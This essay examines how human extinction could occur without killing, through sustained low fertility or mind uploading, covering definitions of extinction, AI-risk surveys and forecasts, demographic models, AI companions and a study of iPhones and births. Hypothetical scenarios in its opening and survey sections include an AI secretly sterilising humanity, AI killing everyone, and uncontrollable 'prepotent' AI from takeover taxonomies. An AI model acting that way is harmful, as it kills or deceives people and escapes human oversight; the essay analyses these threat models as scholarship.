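# Human extinction through childlessness or uploading: how advanced AI could end humanity without killing, and whether that is morally different

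## What counts as human extinction, and how it can happen without killing

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. A species can end because its members are killed or because they stop replacing themselves, though most writing about extinction and advanced AI focuses on killing. For example, humans could be extinct by 2200 because an AI system killed everyone within a week in 2060, or because births dwindled until the last child was born around 2080 and died, very old, in the 2190s. Nearly everyone would call the massacre a catastrophe, but people disagree about the childless case because they disagree about what makes the massacre bad.

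The question is fairly new because, as the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, people thought human extinction was impossible for most of Western history. This was partly because they believed in a Great Chain of Being from which no kind of creature could disappear, and partly because Christianity taught that the world would end in a different way. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christian belief weakened among the educated later that century. Philosophers have explored a range of positions on the ethics of extinction systematically only since about 2015.

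Humanity can end without anyone being killed in two broad ways. The first is too few births. If each generation is smaller than the one before, the population shrinks toward zero, and if births stop altogether, the last person dies about 120 years later. People might choose this, drift into it, or have infertility forced on them. The second is uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a working model of it, called an emulation, on a computer, with the aim of continuing the person's mind. If everyone uploads and nobody has biological children, the species ends when the last human body is gone. Whether anyone died in the process depends on whether an emulation is the same person as the one who was scanned.

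Extinction through childlessness or uploading is non-violent, meaning that humanity ends without anyone deliberately killing people. In violent extinction, humanity ends because the people alive at the time are killed. Non-violent extinction can still be involuntary, for example if an AI system secretly sterilised the whole population.

### Terminal and final extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, asked which kind of extinction the signatories had in mind. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors, meaning beings other than biological humans that take humanity's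 place, such as emulations or AI systems.

Whether an extinction is final does not depend on how violent it is, as the two versions of 2200 show. An AI that kills everyone is itself a successor, as Torres points out, so the massacre is terminal extinction but not final extinction. In the childless version, machines that keep running after the last person dies may also count as successors, in which case that extinction is not final either. If the machines stop too, it is final.

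Torres adds the term normative extinction for cases in which humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. The usual example is consciousness. An AI that turned the Earth into paperclips and experienced nothing would be a successor, but most people who care about successors would find it as worthless as an empty planet.

People often use the broader definitions without saying so. Torres notes that many futurists take "humanity" to include whatever comes after *Homo sapiens*, sometimes on the condition that it has a moral status comparable to that of humans. On that definition, our species could vanish within a century without human extinction having occurred. Torres goes further, arguing that much of the alarm about AI comes from people who would not greatly mind terminal extinction. This is a polemical claim about motives, and Torres concedes that it does not fit every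 signatory of the 2023 statement, but the point about definitions does not depend on it. In *‘Humanity’*, a paper forthcoming in The Monist, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also finds no clear agreement on what the word means, and argues that the meaning people give it depends on what they value about humans. A world of emulations may look like continuity to someone who values reasoning minds, but someone who values the living species will see that it has ended.

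### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, is also distinct from being extinct, the lasting state afterwards in which there are no humans. Dying and being dead differ in much the same way, and a person can dread one without dreading the other. Three families of views differ on how much each contributes to the badness of extinction.

Equivalence views hold that human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On these views, an extinction that causes no suffering and cuts no life short is not bad, because no one would be left to be harmed by the absence of humans.

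Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what the world loses once there are no humans. The largest loss is usually the future people who would never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might live if humanity lasted another ten million years, compared with roughly 8 billion alive now.

People with pro-extinction views think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, for instance because they believe life is not worth living or that people are destroying the biosphere. Most of them reject killing as a means to extinction and would prefer that people choose not to have children.

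So an equivalence theorist condemns the massacre of 2060 but has no complaint about the childless world, on the facts given so far. A further-loss theorist thinks both endings involve the same loss of future, and may think that loss so large that billions of killings add comparatively little, as Derek Parfit concluded after comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The typical pro-extinction theorist condemns the massacre because of the killing and welcomes the other ending. Evidence about AI can't settle this dispute, but evidence about how likely each ending is would help all three. The published estimates mostly don't provide it.

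### What the surveys and forecasts count

The largest survey of AI researchers grouped human extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different wordings, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A researcher who expects a massacre could give the same answer as one who expects eight billion comfortable people with no say in anything. The broadest wording would also cover extinction through falling births, if AI caused it. The narrower wording, about a human inability to control AI systems, would cover it only if loss of control led to the fall in births. The answers don't show which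 of these outcomes respondents expected.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, defined extinction more precisely, as fewer than 5,000 people being alive. As Grace and colleagues report, its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Although the definition doesn't depend on the cause, the 2100 deadline excluded almost everything except killing and, just possibly, a very early and thorough switch to uploading. If every birth on Earth had stopped at the end of 2022, the youngest people would be 77 when 2100 began, and hundreds of millions of people would very probably still be alive. The question would therefore have resolved as "no extinction", even though nobody was having children.

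Other authors have left out the quiet routes deliberately, and usually said so. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its founding definition: an existential risk is one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He left "gradual loss of human fertility" off his list of extinction scenarios because he considered it too unlikely, and he also thought humanity was unlikely to decide collectively to stop reproducing. In his four categories, a "bang" is a relatively sudden disaster, human life continues in a "crunch", and "shrieks" and "whimpers" both require that a civilisation of radically enhanced beings has already arisen. An ordinary humanity that slowly runs out of children fits none of these very well. Bostrom also remarked that if it really were better not to exist, a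 collective end to reproduction should not count as a disaster. That concedes a good deal to the pro-extinction view, because whether the event belongs on a list of risks then depends on settling the ethics first.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, came closer to the subject before setting it aside. They worry mainly about "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have and which humans could not stop. Some prepotent AI would make the Earth unsurvivable. But they also describe an intermediate case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. They allow that this "may be a very important consideration for humanity", then say that in places "human extinction" is shorthand for involuntary human extinction. They also ask whether humanity would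 be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations carried on, and leave the question open because the answer would make little difference to most present-day safety research. That is reasonable for researchers trying to stop an AI from killing people, but it means we could infer little about the risk of voluntary extinction from a drop in the risk they study.

The clearest exclusion of extinction without killing is in Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans into five categories. One is unintentional, and in the other four, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and declining birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so "arguably more time-sensitive to avert", and they apologise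 in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Their reason is fair, though a slow process can also pass a point of no return early. Human survival logically requires blocking all five pathways, as they observe, but blocking them would not be enough, because people could still stop having children.

Their example of unintentional extinction shows that an extinction can be violent without malice. In it, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. Nobody sets out to exterminate humanity, but people still die early in huge numbers, and machines kill those who protest violently, so the case belongs with the massacres.

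### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

One study did use a timescale long enough to include slow endings. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the tournament, brought together people who disagreed sharply about AI in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read, forecast and argued. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

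The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world's annual output below a trillion dollars. The two groups did little to persuade each other. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

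The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed mainly about timing, and their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The organisers listed several severe outcomes: extinction through human misuse of AI, through an AI's intent or by accident; a halving of the population through misuse or misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not want); and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% that at least one of these would happen in that period, and the skeptics gave 30%.

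| At least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The 30% and 40% figures are not long-run odds of extinction, because a future in which humanity is numerous but miserable would also count. It is also unclear how a judge would score a population that halved because people preferred machines to having children. The wording doesn't specify whether that would be misalignment, misuse, or people doing what they like.

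When asked what they expected instead of catastrophe, some skeptics said, among other things, that humans and AI might evolve together and gradually merge. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome does not cleanly fit their criteria. They drew it from written rationales and three follow-up calls, so we can't tell how many skeptics expected a merger or how likely they thought it was. The possibility matters a lot for the definitions because a complete merger could be terminal extinction without a catastrophe, and a forecaster who expected a merger could honestly report a tiny risk. The groups also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, and some participants added that they would not necessarily mind this happening.

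All this is what 22 people thought within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4, so it is too old to use as a current forecast.

Newer work has improved the definitions more than the numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep three endpoints apart: the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They also split the total probability in a useful way. Let E be the event that at least one of these endpoints comes about, and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings on. Then

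P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers endpoints that come with a catastrophe, and the second covers those that come without one. Sienicki and Sienicki use the second term for gradual disempowerment, and warn against dropping it without explicitly assuming that it is zero. Extinction through childlessness or contented uploading would also belong there. Most of the estimates above either concern the first term or blend the two. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probabilities to either, and separate figures for the non-violent routes are hard to find.

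### Five questions to ask of any route

Without good numbers, it helps to be exact about what differs from one ending to another. Five questions do most of that work.

The scenarios differ in whether anyone dies early. Everyone does in the massacre of 2060, but nobody has to in the childless world. With uploading, it depends on what happens to the person in the scanner.

Extinction without killing could involve more suffering than extinction by killing. An AI might in principle kill everyone before anyone noticed, whereas a last generation growing old with no younger people to feed or nurse them could suffer for decades, unless machines did the work.

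A couple who decide against having children consent to their own childlessness, but that does not mean they consent to human extinction. Their neighbours who wanted grandchildren have not consented to it either. Consent is even harder to judge if an AI system shaped the couple's wish not to have children.

Another question is what follows human extinction. There may be nothing, machines without experience, or beings whose lives go better than human lives ever did. An equivalence theorist can ignore this question, but for a further-loss theorist it may matter more than the other four.

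Unlike a massacre, a fall in births can be reversed as long as enough people are able and willing to have children. If all births stopped tomorrow, the youngest girls would reach the end of their fertile years in about half a century, when billions of people would probably still be alive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will go extinct requires further assumptions about biology and technology. Frozen embryos or artificial wombs, for example, might make births possible again. Without such technology, extinction would become inevitable about seventy years before the last person died.

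## Birth rates that stay below replacement

The simplest way for humanity to end without killing is for fertility to fall below replacement everywhere and never recover, which would not require AI. Demographers measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, slightly more than two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents.

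The global fertility rate is now close to replacement level. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* cites 2024 United Nations figures that put it at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in estimates made a decade earlier.

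The UN's population projections may be too high. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) argues that global fertility has probably just fallen below replacement for the first time. It puts the global replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections. The estimates aren't precise enough to identify the exact year fertility fell below replacement, but there is little doubt that it is falling.

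Fertility rates differ widely between countries. Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) quotes World Bank figures for 2023 of 4.5 births per woman in Nigeria, 3.6 in Pakistan, 2.0 in India, 1.6 in the United States, 1.2 in Japan and 1.0 in China. Singapore's rate was 0.87 in 2025. South Korea's has recently been rising from a similar level. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births there rose 14.3% in the first nine months of 2026 and that the third-quarter rate reached 0.9. But deaths still outnumber births, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that marriages, a leading indicator of births, fell 11.7% in September.

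### How fast the numbers would fall

If women have f children each on average, every generation is f/2.1 times the size of the last. Take the present 8.2 billion people as the start and 5,000 as the end, which is the extinction threshold that the 2022 forecasting tournament used. The number of generations in between is

n = ln(8.2 billion / 5,000) / ln(2.1 / f) = 14.3 / ln(2.1 / f).

With 30 years to a generation, this gives:

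| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Years until 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 2,780 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1,280 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 580 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 390 |
| 0 | no next generation | about 120 |

(The last row doesn't come from the formula. It is roughly the longest a human being lives.)

The main thing this sum ignores is age structure. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement, because there are so many potential parents. This is why the UN expects growth until the 2080s. Once the decline is under way, though, the formula does well. Dougan ran a model that follows each age group separately, and at a long-run rate of 1.35 the population took about 151 years to fall by each factor of ten. The formula gives 156. At a rate of 0.6 the figures are 54 and 55 years. Dougan's population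 drops below 10,000 around the year 3002 in the first case and 2434 in the second. (Dougan gives 0.6 as South Korea's current rate, which is too low.)

The calculation also assumes that fertility stays constant for centuries and that nothing else goes wrong. A few thousand people scattered over several continents might have trouble finding partners, and one bad epidemic could kill them all, so the last part of the decline could be faster than the table suggests. The more doubtful assumption is that fertility would stay low long enough for the population to get that small.

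### Why fertility might not recover

Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, have made the best-known case that birth rates could stay low for a very long time, most fully in their 2025 book *After the Spike*. The spike is the shape of a chart of births per year over human history, which rises sharply in the last few centuries and may fall just as steeply. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) assumes that the world follows the UN's projection to 2100 and that every country then settles at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

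The exact rate makes little difference to that total. At 1.8 children per woman, 23% of all human lives are still to come, and at 1.0 it is 14%. Family life with a birth rate below replacement would not have to look strange to most people. Geruso and Spears give the example of nine women: one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three, which averages about 1.67.

Their strongest evidence is completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year had by the end of their fertile lives. The more common total fertility rate measures a single year, so it dips when women postpone having children, even if they later have as many as their mothers did. Among women born since 1950, completed cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with trustworthy records, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them.

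Annual birth rates do recover, but mostly by a small amount and for a short time. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where the annual rate was below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its low point, but 32 of those have since dropped below 1.5 again. Much of the rise came from women no longer postponing births as fast as before. South Korea's recovery may be more than a change in timing, but nobody will know until the women now having children are past childbearing age. Geruso and Spears (2026) write in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that policies to encourage births can likewise change the annual rate a good deal without much changing how many children women have over their lives.

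Geruso and Spears can't find anything that would make fertility settle near two on its own, as people often assume it will. Couples can choose to have two children, but no one controls the average for a population, and Japan has been below replacement for about 50 years without any sign of a pull back upwards. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois also find no support in the data for an expected rebound, according to a summary from their institute, IIASA. They are much less worried about this, because they think persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable.

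Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that *After the Spike* dismisses out of hand the possibility that future generations will want more children. This complaint has some merit. The cohort evidence covers women born between 1950 and around the early 1980s, which is about one generation, whereas extinction at 1.5 children per woman would take more than forty generations. All of that evidence also comes from a crowded world, and we don't know how many children people would want in a world of 50 million, with most of its cities empty and land nearly free.

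The demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, whom Geruso and Spears cite, forecast a 90% chance that global fertility will still be below replacement in 2300, with a median rate of 1.72 children per woman. If the population were 10.2 billion in 2100 and fertility stayed at that median rate for the next two centuries, there would still be roughly 2.7 billion people in 2300. Geruso and Spears think there is little chance that the decline will continue until no one is left. They worry that a much smaller humanity would be poorer, less inventive and easier for some other disaster to wipe out.

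For a further-loss theorist, the size of the loss depends on how long humanity could otherwise have lasted. Geruso and Spears discuss an illustration in which the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people living in each of the next 500 million years. Even 30 billion more births would be a tiny fraction of that total. Almost everyone might also regret the overall result even if every family had as many children as it wanted, because no family can change that result by having another child. Economists call this an externality, and they would not expect it to correct itself.

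### Groups that keep having children

The most serious objection to the extinction story is that fertility differs between groups. Suppose 0.1% of people, about 8 million, belong to a group whose women average four children, and those children stay in the group and have equally large families. The group grows by a factor of 4/2.1, or 1.9, every generation, so it would number 8 billion after about 11 generations, or 320 years. If women in the rest of humanity averaged 1.5 children, that population would by then have shrunk to about 200 million. The total would bottom out at around 1.5 billion after some 180 years and then climb again. On these assumptions, low fertility would change the makeup of humanity but would not bring it close to extinction.

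The argument also has a genetic version, which doesn't need a closed community. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, start from the fact that people from large families are overrepresented in the next generation, while childless people add no one to it. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts, in which case the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. How much of that difference carries over to the next generation depends on heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that is due to genes. Estimates for modern populations tend to lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page used 0.3, which means that fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation if nothing else changes. Adding this to the UN's method raised the median fertility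 forecast for the end of the century from 1.83 to 2.46 children per woman in Europe, and from 1.85 to 2.67 in North America. In their forecast, world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 and is still growing.

So far fertility has fallen instead. The US rate was 1.73 in 2018 and about 1.6 in 2023, and the European Union's was 1.4 in 2023. Collins and Page warned that cultural change could speed up or slow down the rise they forecast, and an increase of 0.05 children per woman every five years is easy to miss when culture is changing fertility faster. But the effect of selection accumulates. In a comment on Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, one of the two argues that anyone who predicts a long decline for cultural reasons has to explain how culture will keep lowering fertility faster than selection raises it. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Perpetually Declining Population?*,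 likewise expects evolution towards higher fertility to show up long before births fall to 10 million a year, even if Geruso and Spears's other assumptions are right.

Geruso and Spears have two replies. The first is that children leave. A high-fertility group grows only if

(children per woman) × (share of children who stay and live the same way) > 2.1,

leaving converts aside. With four children per woman, the group has to keep at least 53% of them. With 2.5 children it has to keep 84%, so a group that kept 80% would shrink even though its own fertility was above replacement.

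The second reply is that fertility is falling in these groups too. Geruso and Spears divided Indian women into 16 groups by education, religion and place, and in all 16 the number of children women had by age 30 was falling. They write that high fertility used to mean six children per woman and now means about 2.5. If it falls to 1.8, a high-fertility group will shrink even if no child ever leaves it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to stay highest in very religious societies, where they guess it will be 1.8.

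Evidence on how strongly fertility passes from parents to children mostly favours Geruso and Spears. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people have about 4% more children for each additional sibling they have. If people with one sibling average 1.6 children, people with five siblings would average just under 1.9, which is still below replacement. Geruso and Spears also cite the economist Tom Vogl, who found that in populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences in fertility between families raise the overall rate by only 4% on average, which would turn a rate of 1.5 into 1.56.

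But these are averages over whole countries, and the objection needs only one exception. A small, strict community such as the Amish, traditional Christians in North America who avoid much modern technology, barely affects a national survey's results. Selection also favors communities whose children stay. Among a hundred strict communities, the ones that lose the fewest members will make up a growing share of the total. And a child who leaves may still have an inherited preference for large families. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that researchers now look for the genetic link between parents' and children's family sizes mostly in people's disposition to want children, since contraception and fertility treatment have made the physical ability to conceive matter less.

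Geruso and Spears ask how a small group could keep its discipline after growing to hundreds of millions. It probably couldn't, at least not unchanged. But a group that relaxed its rules after reaching 500 million would already have delayed extinction by centuries, and other strict groups could form in the meantime. Geruso and Spears also cite simulations in which a high-fertility minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is slower than the 11 generations above, but the delay matters less than it seems, because a group above replacement keeps growing while the rest of the population shrinks.

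Their replies show that a takeover by high-fertility groups is far from guaranteed, and that the population could fall a very long way before it happened. Extinction would require every such group to fail to sustain its numbers, including groups that don't exist yet. Present data don't come close to establishing that this will happen.

### If people lived much longer

Longer lives would slow the decline, but modest gains would slow it very little. At 1.5 children per woman, raising lifespans from 75 to 100 years would delay the population's fall to 5,000 by about 40 years. More people would be alive at any one time, but each generation would still be 71% the size of the last.

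Ending ageing altogether could delay extinction by thousands of years. Suppose that no one aged and that accidents, violence and the remaining diseases killed 1 person in 1,000 each year. With no births at all, the population would halve about every 690 years and take around 14,000 years to fall to 5,000, compared with 120 years for people who age as we do. If women had 1.5 children each at the usual ages, starting from today's 132 million births a year, the population would first grow to roughly 16 billion in about two centuries. Births would then dwindle towards zero, and the population would reach 5,000 only about a thousand years later than with no births at all.

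So a world without ageing could have almost no children and still be thousands of years from extinction. At that death rate, one birth a year per 1,000 people would be enough to keep the population steady, whereas the current birth rate is about 16 per 1,000. A woman could have her two children several centuries apart if medicine had extended fertility along with life. If it hadn't, the point of no return would still come about half a century after the last birth.

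### What AI would have to add

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change their whole forecast, but they don't say in which direction. It might make children cheaper to raise, or it might deepen the decline, for example by automating enough work to hide the harm from a shrinking population. But a further drop in average fertility would not be enough to cause extinction.

AI's effect on birth rates would have to last to cause extinction. If AI lowered the world's birth rate to one child per woman for 200 years and the effect then wore off, about 58 million people would be left. At 2.5 children per woman, the population would return to 8 billion in about 850 years.

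Low fertility would also have to reach every subculture. If 99.9% of people found an AI product more appealing than parenthood, that would leave 8 million who didn't and who would go on having children. They would probably also be the least willing to let the product into their homes, as the Amish keep out much existing technology. When people can refuse an influence that lowers births, those who refuse it therefore tend to become a larger share of the population. To end the species through low births, AI would have to keep changing until it appealed to them too, make children unaffordable even for those who wanted them, or take away the ability to have them.

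## AI companions in place of partners and children

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Companies market some of them, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, and people also form attachments to general chatbots like ChatGPT. Many people might come to prefer AI companions to family life. The worry is that companions take up time and affection that would have gone to other people, so fewer couples form and have children, and that companions improve faster than customs adapt.

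Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, presents much of this argument in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* Chatbots are endlessly patient and expect nothing in return, and Hess thinks they will probably lower births even if people treat them only as entertainment. But he has no data on companions and births, and the surveys of companion use measure habits and attitudes, not family size. There is evidence for some steps in the argument, but whether companions lower births is still untested.

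### Who uses companions, and what for

Estimates of companion use depend heavily on the definition. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% used them for companionship. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17, 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts companion use at 27% of adult internet users, but it also counts people who chat with a general-purpose model for amusement or ask it for advice about a friendship.

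Many people have tried an AI companion, but far fewer use one often or feel attached to it. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 35% had used such an app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports a US and British survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one.

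Few people say they want an AI partner. The Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank that promotes marriage, found with the polling firm YouGov that 7% of Gen Z adults were open to one. Its article *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don't Have to Accept Them* adds that 23% thought AI could replace real-life romance, and that 74% of young adults were uncomfortable with AI romance or found it unethical. Among young adults without a partner, 64% of those earning under $40,000 were against it, compared with 80% of those earning $100,000 or more. The institute opposes these products, but Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) found similar interest, with 8% of adults likely to consider an AI partner.

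If all of that 7% took AI partners and never had children, while everyone else kept to the US average of about 1.6 children per woman, the national rate would fall to about 1.5. Several countries are already far below that. But these people were judging the companions of 2025 and 2026, so their answers are weak evidence of demand for better ones.

### Whether companions replace people

An AI companion lowers births only if it keeps someone from a relationship that would otherwise have led to children. Some users had no prospect of one. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband, described users like herself to Axios as "lonely, not stupid". Practice with a chatbot may even help people meet others. In a Stanford study, autistic adults who rehearsed conversations with Noora, a specialised chatbot, developed empathy skills that carried over to real conversations. But Noora's designers built it for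 rehearsal, whereas a company selling AI companions may earn more the longer its users stay.

Other evidence fits the worry better. LeoDex's *Study* summarises a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, in which frequent users of AI companions reported 46% lower relationship stability than others. We can't tell from this whether companions damage relationships or people in bad relationships turn to companions. An experiment could help separate these explanations. When researchers had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks, those people spent more time with family and friends offline. A similar trial could give AI companions to some single people and not to others, then compare how many dates each group went on.

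### What the iPhone did to births

The closest causal evidence on births comes from smartphones, which also compete with human company for people's time. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the carrier AT&T. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) uses this restriction to compare 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of the population with 1,399 counties where it reached less than 10%. The data run from 2003 to 2011, and the paper treats 2008 as the first year the phone could have affected births because pregnancy takes nine months.

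Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0% in the well-covered counties and by 13.8% in the uncovered ones. But the well-covered counties were also richer and far more urban, so the iPhone may not explain the gap. Myers and Hooper adjusted the comparison in two ways. Entropy balancing gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble the covered ones in race, voting and urban population, and synthetic difference-in-differences to those whose birth rates had moved in parallel with theirs before the iPhone.

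| Age of women | Effect on births, entropy balancing | Effect on births, synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0%* | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4%* | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4%* | −2.5% |

(Averages for 2008 to 2011. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

Myers and Hooper calculate from these estimates that the iPhone explains 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) from 2007 to 2011. The rate fell by 6.2 in those years, and they attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that to the phone. Their abstract opens with the 22% fall since 2007 and gives the percentages without the years, so readers could easily think they apply to the whole fall. The rate fell by about 15 from 2007 to 2024, and 2.1 to 3.2 would be 14 to 21%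 of that. The effect may have grown after 2011, but this method can't measure it because other carriers were selling iPhones by then.

The 33 to 52% figure also depends on births among women aged 30 to 44. Myers and Hooper attribute only 20 to 35% of the decline among women under 30 to the iPhone. The birth rate at ages 30 to 44 rose slightly between 2007 and 2011, but they estimate that it would have risen more without the phone. Counting those missing births raises the phone's share of the overall decline.

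Good mobile coverage might coincide with falling births for reasons unrelated to the iPhone. To check, Myers and Hooper ran the same comparison for Verizon and Sprint, which had strong networks but no smartphones until late 2009. They report no effect on births to women aged 15 to 24 in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, when both carriers had been selling Android phones for over a year, teenage births were falling faster in their areas too.

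### How far to trust the iPhone result

The demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, doubts that any reweighting could make these counties comparable. Only 28% of people in the average uncovered county lived in urban areas, compared with 66% in the average covered one. There were so few good matches that, after entropy balancing, the 1,399 comparison counties carried the statistical weight of 77. The Great Recession also began in December 2007, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. Reason's *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up* (2026) also asks whether the study measured the effect of phones or the different paths of urban and rural births in a recession. Myers and Hooper control for unemployment, income, poverty and house prices, but the same loss of income might affect births differently in a city than in a small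 town.

Dowd also finds the placebo tests less reassuring than Myers and Hooper do. Verizon coverage was associated with lower births at ages 25 to 39 in 2008 and 2009, although Verizon sold no iPhones in those years and no Android phones until November 2009, too late to affect births in either year. Dowd reads the Sprint results as showing a false effect at ages 20 to 24, where Myers and Hooper report none. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the iPhone had arrived in earlier years, entropy balancing produced a false effect larger than the real 2008 estimate in five of the six age groups. The other method did better on this test at ages 15 to 24. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts things the iPhone shouldn't have changed, such as foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the more likely explanation.

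Another objection is that few people had iPhones in the early years. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) puts ownership at 1.6% of US adults in 2008 and 5.5% in 2010. Myers and Hooper had already addressed this objection with a rough calculation. By 2011 about 15% of people in their early twenties in covered counties had an iPhone, so if couples formed at random, at least one partner would have one in 27% of couples. Those couples would need to have 14 to 37% fewer births to produce the effect Myers and Hooper estimate for 2011. That is a large drop for a phone whose App Store opened only in July 2008, though phones can also affect people who don't own one if their friends stop going out.

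The estimates for women under 25 are more credible than the headline percentages, which include the ages at which the Verizon test failed. Myers and Hooper found no effect among Black women, a result they admit is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

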